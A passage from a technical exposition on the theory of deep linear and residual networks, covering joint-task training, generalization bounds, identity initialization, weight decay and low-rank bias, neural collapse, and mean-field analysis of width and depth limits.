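For two one-mode tasks of equal strength s whose input directions have cosine q, the joint data contain modes of strength s√(1 + q) and s√(1 − q). With 100 inputs and 50 outputs per task, a mode of strength 0.84 is just too weak to detect alone. Training the tasks jointly gives 100 outputs and raises the threshold to 1, but the shared mode exceeds it when q is above 0.41. Joint training can also hurt. If both tasks have strength 1.2 and q = 0.5, the joint modes have strengths 1.47 and 0.85. The second is below the threshold, so the student learns what the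 tasks share but not what distinguishes them. Lampinen and Ganguli found that a task with a strong signal benefits from joint training only if the other task is closely aligned with it.

### Why a bound based only on architecture is loose

Many theoretical bounds on generalization depend on a network's size and shape. Lampinen and Ganguli conclude that any such bound is likely to be very loose. For a square teacher with one mode, the test error at the best stopping time is 1 − r², whatever the width of the student. This error is 1 when s ≤ 1, 0.21 when s = 3 and 0.02 when s = 10. A bound that holds for this architecture on every task must be at least 1, so when s = 10 it is at least fifty times the actual error.

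The argument requires only one network and two tasks, and it does not depend on linearity. Advani and Saxe trained ReLU networks with a fixed random first layer on 300 examples. Their largest network, with 16,326 hidden units, perfectly fitted labels that were almost random and did badly on new inputs. When the labels were almost clean, a network of the same size came close to the lowest possible test error.

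The formula is independent of width only at the best stopping time. Without early stopping, a linear network's architecture matters a great deal. In the 100 × 100 example with s = 3, a student with one hidden unit that trains to the end has a test error of 0.26, compared with about 11 for a student with 100 hidden units.

The argument also allows bounds that take the data or the trained weights into account. Bounds commonly use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random labels. Once a network has more hidden units than examples, it can match any labels, and the bound no longer limits the test error. It also fails to predict the trend in the simulations, where the widest networks overfitted less than those of intermediate width. Advani and Saxe derived a different bound, based on how large the output weights can grow during training. That size depends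 on the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the hidden layer's activity. Their bound shrinks as the width grows beyond the number of examples, as does the gap between test and training error in their simulations.

### Directions without data and the identity start

Frozen directions matter for networks with skip connections because of how these networks are initialized. The following argument is derived from the gradient flow equations and is not a published result. Suppose every training input is perpendicular to some direction q. The gradient of the first layer contains the training inputs as a factor, so W_1 q never changes. If the teacher is symmetric and q is one of its modes, the later layers also do not change along q, because no example activates that hidden direction. The mode keeps its starting strength, which is close to 0 in a plain network with small initial weights and 1 in a linear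 residual network whose trained parts start at zero.

If the teacher has strength s along q, this direction adds s² to the plain network's test error and (s − 1)² to the residual network's. Starting from the identity therefore gives lower error when s is above ½. Over many directions without data, it gives lower error when their average strength is above ½.

The table applies this to teachers with 100 directions, noiseless examples that reach 40 of them, and training that runs to the end.

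| Teacher | Plain, small weights | Identity start |
|---|---|---|
| Half the strengths 0.9, half 1.1 | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| Five modes of strength 3, data reach two of them | 0.60 | 1.53 |
| Five modes of strength 3, data reach all of them | 0.00 | 1.33 |

*Test error relative to a student that always outputs zero. In the first row the data reach both strengths equally often.*

A network's error in directions absent from the training data depends on the map it computes before training. When the teacher is close to the identity, the residual network's error is at most 0.1 in each of these directions. When the teacher has low rank, the residual network copies every such direction to its output at full strength, although the correct output is almost always zero, and it does worse than a network that always outputs zero. Two-layer blocks whose trained parts start small give the same results, since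 they also begin as the identity. A residual network whose last layer starts at zero gives the same results as the plain network.

Early stopping from an identity start shrinks all modes equally towards the identity, whereas in a plain network with small initial weights it filters out weak modes. Near the identity all modes learn at the same speed, so the student's departure from I grows as (1 − e^(−Lt))(M̂ − I), with signal and noise in fixed proportion. If the squared entries of M − I and of Z each add up to 1, the error is lowest halfway to M̂, where it is 0.5, compared with 1 at the start and end of training.

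Published theorems already contain the claim about unseen directions for one-layer networks with any linear teacher. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021) study networks that start from weights learned on an earlier task. They state the known result that the test error equals the gap between the starting weights and the teacher in the directions without data, weighted by how much test inputs vary there. Lampinen and Ganguli's formula for small training sets likewise includes the squared starting strength once for each unseen direction.

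With more layers, the result is exact only if the teacher maps the space spanned by the training inputs into itself. Suppose a two-layer student starts at the identity in the plane and sees only the input (1, 0), which the teacher sends to (1, k). The length of the student's output for the unseen input (0, 1) then grows from 1 to about 1 + k²/8, or 1.02 for k = 0.4. The correction is small when the teacher is close to the identity, but may not be otherwise. Shachaf and colleagues found that depth changes where a fine-tuned linear network ends up.

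Real data usually vary at least slightly in every direction. In *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022), the inputs vary by a small amount σ in the extra directions. Gradient descent then eventually removes the effect of the starting weights in those directions, but the time this takes grows as 1/σ², and so does the number of examples needed to determine the weights there. With σ = 0.1, a direction takes about a hundred times as long as one with variance 1, so over an ordinary training run it behaves much like a direction with no variation.

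*Identity Crisis* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2019) is the closest published test. It trained networks to reproduce their input from a single example, an image of a handwritten 7. A one-layer linear network with random starting weights reproduced the part of a new image that resembled the 7 and turned the rest into noise, as the paper's theorem for this case predicts. Deeper plain networks, linear or ReLU, tended to output the 7 regardless of the input. The frozen first layer does not prevent this, because the later layers still train and random weights send seen and unseen directions through the same hidden units.

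Adding a skip around every two layers of the ReLU networks pushed them strongly towards copying any input correctly, though the outputs became noisier with depth. This agrees with the derivation for a teacher equal to the identity. However, the networks were nonlinear, their trained parts started at random values, and Zhang and colleagues judged the skip networks from pictures of their outputs. The identity is also the most favourable teacher possible for skip connections, so the experiment does not test the prediction that skip networks do worse than plain ones on a low-rank teacher.

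## Which solutions weight decay favours in linear residual networks

In the previous section's examples, the initial weights determined what a network computed in directions that its training data did not cover. Weight decay removes that dependence because it pulls every weight towards zero, including weights that the data do not affect. Training then favours maps that the network can compute with small weights, and the architecture determines which maps those are.

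### Representation cost

With a weight decay coefficient γ, gradient flow descends the loss plus γ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. Weights of different sizes can compute the same map. In the two-weight network, (1, 1) and (2, ½) both compute f(x) = x, but their squares sum to 2 and 4.25. A map's representation cost is the smallest sum of squared weights with which a network can compute it. The values below are half this sum, to match the decay term.

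Dai, Karzand and Srebro (2021), in *Representation Costs of Linear Neural Networks*, point out that minimising the penalised loss over the weights is equivalent to minimising

E(M′) + γ × cost(M′)

over the maps M′ that the network can compute. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, develop this idea for any model with adjustable parameters, including deep ReLU networks. The equivalence concerns the lowest point of the penalised loss and does not depend on how training gets there.

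In a plain network, a mode of strength s is a product of L numbers. Their squares have the smallest sum when the numbers are all equal to s^(1/L), so the mode costs (L/2) s^(2/L). Dai and colleagues proved that unaligned weights cannot do better, as long as no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output. The cost of a map is therefore

(L/2) Σ s_i^(2/L)

With two layers, this penalty is the sum of the singular values, called the nuclear norm. Weight decay then subtracts γ from the strength of every mode of the training data and removes the modes weaker than γ. With more layers, the penalty depends less on the strength of the modes and more on their number. The table compares a map with one mode of strength 4, written diag(4, 0), with a map with two modes of strength 2.

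| Layers | Cost of diag(4, 0) | Cost of diag(2, 2) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.66 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 6.60 | 11.49 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 51.4 | 101.4 | 1.97 |

The ratio approaches 2, the ratio of the ranks. The second map is also the average of diag(4, 0) and diag(0, 4), which have equal weight-decay penalties, but its own penalty is larger. Under any norm, the average of two maps is no larger than the larger of the two, so with more than two layers the penalty does not behave like a norm. Ongie and Parhi prove the corresponding result for ReLU networks of more than two layers.

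### Why skip connections seem to rule out a low-rank bias

In a plain network, weight decay penalizes each layer for every direction it passes on. Passing d directions through L layers unchanged adds dL/2 to the penalty, so dropping directions greatly reduces the penalty in a deep network. A residual layer passes its input on unchanged when A = 0, which adds no penalty. In a linear residual network that consists only of residual layers, the identity therefore has the lowest penalty of any map, even though it has the highest possible rank.

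Boix-Adserà (2025), in *On the Inductive Bias of Infinite-Depth ResNets and the Bottleneck Rank*, showed that a low-rank bias can exist all the same. The explanation lies in the embedding and unembedding layers, which have no skip connection. Consider the network

W_out (I + A_R) ⋯ (I + A_1) W_in

with R residual blocks between the embedding W_in and the unembedding W_out. If every A is zero, a mode of strength s needs two outer weights whose product is s, and the cheapest choice costs s. Without help from the blocks, the network therefore has the nuclear norm as its cost, and the identity on d directions costs d.

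The blocks can also amplify the signal, which allows the outer weights to be smaller, but each mode must be amplified separately. Boix-Adserà's penalty counts the squared weights of the blocks λ times as heavily as those of the outer layers, so λ determines how much of the amplification happens in the blocks.

### The cost with two-layer blocks

Suppose each A is a product A_2A_1, as in a two-layer block. To multiply a mode by 1 + c, the block needs two weights with product c, which cost at least λc. Equal blocks are the cheapest way to reach a given total amplification. If z is the product of the two outer weights, a mode therefore costs

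z + λRc, where z (1 + c)^R = s

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives (1 + c)^(R+1) = s/λ. For a mode with s > λ the cost is

λ [(R + 1)(s/λ)^(1/(R+1)) − R]

For a mode with s ≤ λ amplification does not pay, and the cost is s. As R grows, (1 + c)^R approaches e^T with T = Rc, and the cost per mode approaches

λ (1 + ln(s/λ)) for s > λ, and s for s ≤ λ

The cost of the whole map is the sum over its modes.

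For a mode of strength s = 4 with λ = 0.01, the outer weights are 0.1 each and together add 0.01 to the weight decay penalty. The blocks amplify the signal 400 times, which adds 0.01 × ln 400 ≈ 0.06. A mode of strength 2 needs an amplification of 200, which makes the penalty only slightly smaller. One strong mode therefore has a much smaller penalty than two modes of half its strength, although their nuclear norms are equal.

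When λ = 1, the formula for finite depth gives a penalty of (R + 1) s^(1/(R+1)) − R for a mode with s > 1. The first term is the penalty in a plain network with the same number of trained matrices, 2R + 2. Skip connections reduce this by R per mode, which is the plain network's penalty for passing the mode through 2R layers unchanged. With ten blocks, the penalties for diag(4, 0) and diag(2, 2) are 12.48 and 23.43 in the plain network but 2.48 and 3.43 in the residual one. The ratio between them falls from 1.88 to 1.39, so at λ = 1 skip connections weaken the preference for low rank without removing it.

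Dai and colleagues had already found that, for a general class of linear residual networks, a map's representation cost approaches that of the shortest path through the network as the map shrinks towards zero, and that of the longest path as the map grows. Here the shortest path consists of the two outer layers, which gives the nuclear norm, and the longest runs through all 2R + 2 matrices.

### One-layer blocks

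With one-layer blocks, amplifying by 1 + c takes a single weight c, which costs in proportion to c². Splitting an amplification e^T over R blocks gives c ≈ T/R in each, so the squares add up to only T²/R. With a fixed penalty, amplification becomes free as the network gets deeper. To get a non-trivial limit, the penalty on the blocks has to carry an extra factor of R. The cost per mode then approaches

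λ (T + T²/2), where T e^T = s/λ

| λ | Block | diag(4, 0) | diag(2, 2) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | One layer | 3.92 | 3.96 | 1.01 |
| 100 | Two layers | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | One layer | 1.92 | 2.43 | 1.26 |
| 1 | Two layers | 2.39 | 3.39 | 1.42 |
| 0.01 | One layer | 0.146 | 0.233 | 1.60 |
| 0.01 | Two layers | 0.070 | 0.126 | 1.80 |

*Representation costs in the limit of infinitely many blocks.*

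For both kinds of block, a large λ gives the nuclear norm and a small λ shifts the preference towards minimizing rank. This shift is logarithmic and therefore slow, and with two-layer blocks the ratio is still only 1.91 at λ = 10⁻⁶. It can still have a large effect on which map is preferred. At λ = 0.01, a single mode has a smaller penalty than two modes of strength 2 as long as its strength is below about 1,090. This limit is 10.9 at λ = 1 and 4 under the nuclear norm.

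Most training runs use one decay coefficient for all layers, so the branch scale β sets λ. In a two-layer block, amplifying by c requires two weights whose product is c/β, so the effective λ is 1/β. With R = 100 blocks and β = 1/√R = 0.1, λ is 10. The penalty on any map whose modes are all weaker than 10 is then its nuclear norm, with no extra preference for low rank. With one-layer blocks, β = 1/√R provides the factor of R needed above, so λ = 1.

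### Why no other weights are cheaper

The calculation assumed that the weights align with the modes of the map. A lower bound based on three facts about singular values shows that misaligned weights cannot do better.

For every k, the product of the k largest singular values of a matrix product is at most the product of the k largest singular values from every factor. The i-th singular value of a residual block I + A_2A_1 is at most 1 plus the i-th singular value of A_2A_1, so the trained part A_2A_1 limits how much the block can amplify its input. The sum of the singular values of A_2A_1 is at most half the sum of the squared entries of A_1 and A_2.

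Together these mean that the weight decay penalty of any weights that compute M is at least the total penalty of some set of aligned modes. When the strengths of these modes are sorted from largest to smallest, their running products are at least as large as those of M. The penalty per mode is an increasing, convex function of ln s, so by a standard inequality the total penalty of this set is at least that of M's modes. The argument works for both kinds of block.

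### Nonlinear networks and the bottleneck rank

Rank is defined for matrices, so Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, proposed the bottleneck rank for nonlinear functions. It is the smallest k for which the function can be written as f(x) = h(g(x)), where g outputs only k numbers. He compared it with the Jacobian rank, the largest rank of the function's matrix of derivatives over all inputs. The two differ in one of his examples, a function that folds the plane onto its two diagonals. Near almost every input, the output varies only along a line, so the Jacobian rank is 1. But the function leaves points on the diagonals in place, and continuous maps cannot encode the points of a cross as single numbers and then recover them, so the bottleneck rank is 2.

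For plain networks with ReLU-like nonlinearities, Jacot proved that the representation cost divided by depth ends up between these two ranks as depth grows. This is because, as in linear networks, most layers of a very deep network only pass k numbers along, and each layer adds to the cost for all k of them. Jacot and Kaiser (2024), in *Hamiltonian Mechanics of Feature Learning*, call this the cost of identity. They study "leaky" residual networks, which lie between plain and residual ones, and find that when the cost of identity dominates, the middle layers compress the signal to few dimensions.

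Ordinary residual networks avoid this penalty, but the argument from amplification still applies. Boix-Adserà concluded that deep nonlinear residual networks can also favour a low bottleneck rank. In a sketch of the argument for ReLU blocks x + A_2 ReLU(A_1x), the embedding shrinks the input to a tiny size, some blocks compute g, others amplify the k resulting numbers, and the rest compute h. The penalty for amplification is about λk ln(1/λ), while the penalty for g and h is λ times a constant that measures how complicated they are. When λ is small enough, the logarithm dominates and the total penalty depends mostly on k.

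The Jacobian rank gives a lower limit. The derivative of the network at any input is a linear residual network with some hidden units switched off. Switching units off cannot increase the weights, so the weight decay penalty needed to represent the function is at least the value the linear formula gives for its derivative at any input.

The result therefore requires many blocks, outer layers that carry weight decay, and a very small λ. For example, if the function with the smaller bottleneck needs a g and h that add 20λ more to the loss, weight decay favours it only when ln(1/λ) exceeds 20, which means λ must be below about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Weight decay is also only one measure of simplicity. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) instead uses a weighted sum of absolute weights and proves that residual networks that are simple by that measure correspond to small logical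 circuits.

### Whether training finds the cheapest map

Boix-Adserà cautions that training may not find the solution with the lowest cost. Jacot's experiments support this concern. A nonlinear function of bottleneck rank 1 can fit any finite data set by projecting the inputs onto a line and connecting the required outputs along it. For very deep plain networks, the global minimum is therefore close to rank 1 even when the true function has a higher rank. Gradient descent never reached this minimum in his experiments. In one, he trained a 13-layer network on 500 examples from a function of rank 4 with 50 inputs, and the middle layers settled at about rank 4. Jacot suspects that training stopped in one of many local minima.

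There is some evidence that training moves plain linear networks towards lower-rank solutions. *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* (2023) classifies the minima of the penalised loss by rank and shows that stochastic gradient descent can jump from any minimum to one of lower rank but cannot jump back. *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) derives low-rank weights from the conditions that hold at any stationary point of gradient descent with weight decay, so the result does not require training to reach the global minimum.

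In a plain network with three or more layers, the weight decay penalty s^(2/L) rises infinitely steeply from zero, so weak modes get trapped there. In the residual network, the penalty starts with slope 1, as in a plain two-layer network, because a weak mode can pass through the skip connections and needs only the outer weights. The mode can therefore grow from a small start whenever its strength in the data exceeds γ.

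### What low rank means for test error

When the teacher has low rank, the residual network's cost can be a better regularizer than the nuclear norm. The calculation below, which is not a published result, combines the cost formula with the previous section's noise model. In that section, a mode of true strength 3 appeared at 3.33, the noise reached up to 2, and the best learned strength was 2.67.

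A two-layer plain network needs γ = 2 to remove the whole band. This also reduces the teacher's mode by 2, to 1.33, and gives a test error of 0.41. In a very deep residual network with two-layer blocks, weight decay reduces a mode of learned strength u > λ by only γλ/u. With γ = 2.22 and λ = 0.8, every noise mode goes to zero and the teacher's mode settles at 2.67. The test error is then 0.21, the lowest possible for this student. Both networks have only one minimum in this example, so the result does not depend on the initialization.

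When the teacher has full rank, the same preference hurts generalization. On the previous section's teacher with strengths of 0.9 and 1.1, where the data miss 60 of 100 directions, starting from the identity without weight decay gave a test error of 0.006. With weight decay on the embedding and unembedding, each unseen direction adds to the penalty without reducing the training loss, so its strength decays to zero. The test error is then at least 0.60, as it is for a plain network that starts with small weights.

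A low rank helps most when the data alone don't determine the solution. Hou, Sra and Yurtsever (2025), in *Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization*, tried to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 3 from 900 of its 10,000 entries, which many other matrices also fit. Even without weight decay, gradient descent on a product of two factors found an approximately low-rank matrix, and a version with bounded factors found one of rank exactly 3.

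When a classifier trains well past the point of fitting its examples, its last layer often shows neural collapse, in which all examples of a class end up at one point and the points for different classes spread out as evenly as possible. With K classes these points span K − 1 directions, so ten classes need rank 9. *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2024) showed that, in plain deep models with weight decay, lower-rank solutions can have a lower regularized loss than neural collapse. *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* (Garrod and Keating, 2024) extended the result to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Garrod and Keating argue that training still often reaches neural collapse because it occupies more of the loss surface than the lower-rank solutions.

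Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, found that depth favours low rank even without weight decay, because low-rank weights can produce larger outputs for the same norm. Suppose four matrices of equal Frobenius norm are multiplied together, each spreading its weight evenly over r directions. The norm of the product is about 9.5 times larger for r = 2 than for r = 9. A larger output makes a classifier more confident, which lowers the training loss. But low rank can also make classes easier to confuse. With r = 2, ten classes arranged around a circle are only 36 degrees apart, compared with 96 degrees under neural collapse, where r = 9.

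To test this, the team put plain ReLU layers on top of ResNet-20, a small residual network. Adding more of these layers lowered the effective rank of the outputs, a count of modes that gives weak ones little weight. Across 45 networks trained on MNIST, those with lower effective rank generally had worse test results. The exceptions were some networks with high effective rank, which also did badly, and those with neural collapse, which did best.

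Garrod and colleagues suggest that skip connections may be one reason neural collapse is so common, because most of the networks in which researchers first observed it had them. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves part of this. For one-layer blocks with a fixed weight decay, the global optima approach neural collapse as depth grows, because the weight-decay penalty on the blocks vanishes in the way described above. For two-layer blocks the penalty does not vanish, and the proof needs a decay on the blocks that shrinks with depth. Two-layer blocks with fixed decay, the case closest to Boix-Adserà's setting, remain an open problem. The paper's networks normalise the features after every block, which prevents them from reducing the penalty by shrinking the signal.

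Rank alone is therefore a poor predictor of test error. *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* reports that stronger decay lowered the rank of the weights even in networks that misclassified many examples. Among the 306 image models trained on CIFAR-10 for *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026), two of the eight vision transformers with nine layers and no skip connections collapsed to rank 1 and did no better than guessing. None of the versions with skip connections collapsed, and six ResNets kept an effective rank between 11.6 and 14.5.

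Large language models, however, have a very low effective rank despite their skip connections. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) measured how a small change at the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, which represents each position with 4,096 numbers, affects its last layer. The effective rank of this response was 6.7. In OLMo, it was about 326 before training and 42 afterwards, so training lowered it. The measurements do not separate the effect of weight decay from other possible causes, such as the data and the optimiser.

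## Random starts at large width and depth

Weight decay removes the influence of the starting weights only in the long run. Until then the start matters, and the exact solutions for training depended on starting weights chosen to suit the task. Engineers start their networks from random numbers, and a random start breaks every condition behind the one-mode equation:

- The singular directions of a random matrix have nothing to do with the modes of the target, so the start is not aligned.
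- Neighbouring layers are balanced only on average. In n × n layers whose entries have variance 1/n, the eigenvalues of each WWᵀ spread between 0 and 4.
- A random sample of inputs is not white. With twice as many examples as input dimensions, the sample varies 34 times as much along its best-covered direction as along its worst.

Very small random weights avoid part of the problem, because the layers align during the plateau. Weights of ordinary size don't.

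Large networks are more predictable than small ones. When a vector passes through a random layer of width n, its squared length changes by a random factor that averages 1 and has a standard deviation of √(2/n), which is 14% at width 100 and 1.4% at width 10,000. The individual weights stay random, but sums over many weights stay close to their averages, so a theory can predict the loss curve without the exact starting weights. Physicists developed this approach, called dynamical mean-field theory, to study disordered magnets.

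### A theory for random weights and random data

Bordelon and Pehlevan, in *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, applied it to deep linear networks of any depth. Their network has D inputs, hidden layers of width n, one output and independent Gaussian initial weights. It trains on P random examples from a linear teacher with noise of variance σ². They let n, D and P grow together, keeping n/D, P/D and the number of training steps fixed. Most earlier theories of wide networks let n grow alone, which hides any effect that depends on those ratios.

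Because the network is linear, one can add up the training inputs, each weighted by its current error, and send the single resulting vector through the layers. In a nonlinear network, one would have to track every training example through every layer. Let h_l(t) be the vector that reaches layer l at step t, and g_l(t) the corresponding vector propagated back from the output. Each gradient step adds a multiple of g_{l+1}(t) h_l(t)ᵀ to the weight matrix between them. This update has rank one, so after t steps each weight matrix is its random starting matrix plus t rank-one matrices.

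One kind of quantity the theory uses is the correlation function, which is the average h_l(t)·h_l(t′)/n for a pair of training steps t and t′, and likewise for g. It measures how similar the signal in a layer is at the two steps. The losses are also correlation functions. The training loss is the mean squared error on the training examples, and the test loss is the mean squared gap between the network's map and the teacher's, plus σ².

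Response functions are needed because the random starting matrix remains part of the layer and multiplies the signal again at every step. Its output at step 10 is not fresh noise, since the signals of the first nine steps have already shaped what it receives. A response function measures how far a small push to the noise at step t′ would move the signal at a later step t. With both kinds of quantity, every entry of h_l in a middle layer of a plain network follows the same equation:

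h_l(t) = noise + Σ_{t′<t} [R(t, t′) + ηρ C(t, t′)] g_l(t′)

Here η is the learning rate, and R and C are the response and correlation functions of the layer below. The term with R comes from reusing the starting matrix, and the term with C comes from the updates that training has added to it. The network divides its output by ρ, which sets how rich training is. With a large ρ the weights must move far to fit the target, and with a small ρ training is lazy. The equations for all layers form a closed system, which a computer can solve one training step at a time without simulating any weights.

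### Three parts of the test loss

Apart from σ², the predicted test loss is a sum of three terms.

- The bias is the error that would remain after averaging the predictions of many networks, each with its own random start and its own training sample.
- The limited-width variance comes from the differences between random starts.
- The limited-data variance comes from the differences between training samples.

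The bias itself depends on n/D and P/D, so averaging many narrow networks does not give the predictions of a wide one.

If the teacher's weights have variance 1, the theory gives a bias of 1 before training and a limited-width variance of D/(nρ²). At ρ = 1, the random start doubles the error when the network is as wide as its input (n = D) and increases it by a quarter when the network is four times as wide. In the lazy limit, where ρ goes to zero, this variance grows without bound, and Bordelon and Pehlevan remove it by subtracting the network's initial output.

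Limited data has a similar effect on the first step. With noiseless labels, the squared length of the noise in the estimated gradient is D/P times that of the true gradient. If P = D, half of the first step's squared length is noise. Full-batch training reuses the same examples, so this noise pushes the weights in related directions at every step, and training and test loss diverge. In the simulations, networks fitted small data sets faster, and more data did not always lower the test loss after long training.

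Online training draws a fresh batch at every step, so the noise is independent across steps. In simulations, small batches slowed training but did not impose a lower limit on the loss as long as training was stable. Wider networks and larger batches always did better.

Whether wider networks also train faster depends on how ρ scales with the width n. If ρ stays fixed as n grows (mean-field or μP scaling), wide networks learn faster than narrow ones and the best learning rate hardly changes. If ρ shrinks as 1/√n (NTK scaling), wide networks become lazier and learn more slowly at a fixed learning rate, and the best learning rate rises with width. Bordelon and Pehlevan estimate that when training is very rich, the largest stable learning rate in deep networks rises almost in proportion to width. The scaling matters in practice because engineers want to tune the learning rate on a small network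 and reuse it on a large one.

### Learning rates across depth

In the residual version, each layer between the embedding and the unembedding is I + βA, where A starts with Gaussian entries of variance 1/n.

Skip connections complicate the theory because they carry the noise added at each layer into every later layer. In a plain network, the equations for one layer involve only its neighbours, but in a residual network they must include the response of each layer to every other layer. The number of response functions therefore grows as L² instead of L.

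A short calculation explains why the branch scale matters so much. On average, each residual layer multiplies the squared length of the signal by 1 + β² on the way forward and again on the way back. If all layers train, the speed at which a wide network's output first responds to gradient descent is therefore proportional to

(1 + β²)^(L−1) × [Lβ² + 2(1 + β²)]

with L residual layers. The largest learning rate that is stable at the start is inversely proportional to this number.

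| Residual layers | β = 1 | β = 1.25/√L |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 | 10.6 |
| 10 | 7,168 | 14.3 |
| 30 | 18 billion | 16.0 |
| Infinitely many | Infinite | 17.0 |

*Initial speed of learning in a wide linear residual network with random weights.*

The table matches the learning-rate sweeps mentioned earlier, in which the best rate depended strongly on depth only at β = 1. Bordelon and Pehlevan's theory reproduced the sweeps at both branch scales. With β proportional to 1/√L, the whole loss curve also converged to a limit as depth grew. Increasing ρ sped up training without changing its initial speed, whereas a larger branch scale changed both the initial speed and the overall speed.

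Solving the equations can take more computation than training the network. For T training steps, the residual theory takes on the order of L²T³ operations, while full-batch training takes n²LPT for a network with L layers and width n trained on P examples. Leaving out constant factors, with 50 layers, width 1,000 and 1,000 examples, solving the equations for 100 steps takes about 1/2,000 as many operations as training, but for 10,000 steps it takes about five times as many.

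The theory also covers only a limited class of tasks. With one output, the target has a single mode, so the theory doesn't address the order in which a network learns its modes. It extends to a fixed number of outputs, but this requires tracking every pair of them. Bordelon and Pehlevan leave learning-rate schedules, normalization layers and nonlinearity for future work.

### Power-law data

Real inputs vary far more along some directions than others. Bordelon and Pehlevan model this with input variances that fall as k^(−a), where k is the direction's rank. The teacher's contribution to the output variance falls as k^(−aδ−1). A small δ makes the task hard because much of the target lies along directions in which the inputs barely vary.

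A lazy network's loss falls as t^(−δ). A rich network of very large width does better on hard tasks:

loss ∝ t^(−2δ/(1+δ)) for δ < 1

For δ = ½, the exponent rises from 0.5 to 0.67, so reducing the loss by a factor of 100 takes 1,000 times as many steps instead of 10,000 times.

The speed-up comes from the weights growing during training. Suppose this growth turns the effective training time from t into t^χ, so that the loss falls as t^(−δχ). The added speed is proportional to t^(χ−1), and the theory's equations also give it as proportional to t times the loss, or t^(1−δχ). Setting the two exponents equal gives χ = 2/(1 + δ). When δ is 1 or more, the loss falls too fast for weight growth to keep speeding up training, and the loss falls as t^(−δ) in both rich and lazy networks.

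This argument gives the same exponent at every depth, matching an earlier result for one hidden layer. Simulated networks of finite width eventually fell behind the prediction. For power-law data the mean-field equations are approximate, but they became accurate once width and batch size reached about 16.

### Whether the order of the limits matters

The behavior of a network as its width and depth go to infinity can depend on which grows first, so a theory of this limit has to specify the order. In a plain network of width n and depth L whose random weights have variance 1/n, the squared length of the signal averages 1 at any depth, but for a typical random start it is about e^(−L/n). The signal therefore keeps its length if the width grows first and vanishes if the depth grows first. At width 100 and depth 1,000, the typical squared length is about 0.00005.

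In a residual network of width n and depth L with branch scale 1/√L, each layer changes the logarithm of the signal's squared length by a random amount with variance 4/(nL). Over all L layers, the variance adds up to 4/n at any depth, and the typical squared length grows by a factor of e^(1−2/n). Before training, the result is therefore the same whether width or depth is taken to infinity first, as Hayou and Yang proved in 2023.

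The layers are independent at the start, but the gradient for each layer depends on all the others, so a single training step makes them dependent. Zhang and Hayou (2026), in *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks*, extend the result to training. They fix the embedding and unembedding, train the residual layers on one example with squared error, and give the starting weights variance 1/n. After any fixed number of ordinary gradient descent steps, the output converges in probability to the same number however width and depth grow, meaning that the chance of a noticeable deviation from that number goes to zero.

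One can check the limit after the first step by hand. The initial output is close to zero, with a typical size of about √(e/n) when the first hidden vector has entries of unit variance. A gradient step changes the output by the learning rate times the error, times the average over layers of the forward signal's mean square times the backward signal's. At layer l these are q₀(1 + 1/L)^(l−1) and (1 + 1/L)^(L−l), where q₀ is the mean square of the first hidden vector's entries. Their product is the same for every layer:

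q₀ (1 + 1/L)^(L−1), which tends to q₀e

Terms that combine the updates of two or more layers vanish at large width, because they involve the average product of nearly uncorrelated forward and backward signals. For a target y, the output is therefore ηyq₀e, which is 0.272 with unit input scale, target 1 and step size 0.1.

| Residual layers | Output after one step, at infinite width | Distance from the limit |
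|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.236 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 0.268 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 0.271 | 0.0004 |

### Rare runs and gradient clipping

Zhang and Hayou proved that, at every fixed width, the average of the squared output after one step of plain gradient descent grows to infinity with depth. The growth comes from random starts so rare that nobody would ever see one.

Consider a network with one unit per layer and 100 layers, each of which multiplies its input by 1 + A/10, where A is a standard Gaussian number. Suppose every A lies between 2.5 and 5, which has a probability of about 10⁻²²¹. Every layer then multiplies by at least 1.25, so the initial output is at least about 5 billion. The gradient multiplies this error by the amplification of the other 99 layers, so one step with η = 0.1 moves each layer by about 10¹⁶. After the step, the output is the product of 100 such layers and exceeds 10¹⁶⁰⁰.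 The squared output is so large that, despite the tiny probability of this case, its average over random starts is astronomically large, even though practically every run ends near its usual value.

Gradient clipping, a standard safeguard that shrinks any gradient longer than a threshold τ, removes the problem. No step can then move the weights by more than ητ in total. With clipping, Zhang and Hayou prove that the root-mean-square distance between the output and its limit is at most

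C (1/√n + 1/√L)

along every path on which both dimensions grow. In the one-step example the gradient's length tends to √e ≈ 1.65, so a threshold of 2 leaves ordinary runs alone. A threshold of 1 would shorten every typical step and lower the limiting output from 0.272 to 0.165.

The width term cannot be improved, since the untrained output already has size of order 1/√n, but the depth term probably can be. Zhang and Hayou trained networks on a small synthetic regression task and measured a width error close to 1/√n and a depth error that approached 1/L after the first few steps, the same depth rate as in the hand calculation above. They also trained networks along five paths, from twice as deep as wide to twenty times as wide as deep, on the synthetic task and on the particle-physics data set HIGGS. In both cases, the outputs approached a common value as the smaller of width and depth grew.

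The constant C depends on the number of training steps, which the theorem holds fixed while the network grows. The theorem therefore does not show that networks trained to convergence agree.

### The smaller branch scale 1/L

With branch scale 1/√L, the random parts of the layers act like steps of a random walk. Each has size 1/√L, and because they point in unrelated directions, L of them add up to order 1. As depth grows, the signal's path through the network approaches a diffusion, with depth in the role of time. Training changes each layer by only order 1/L, but these changes reinforce one another and also add up to order 1.

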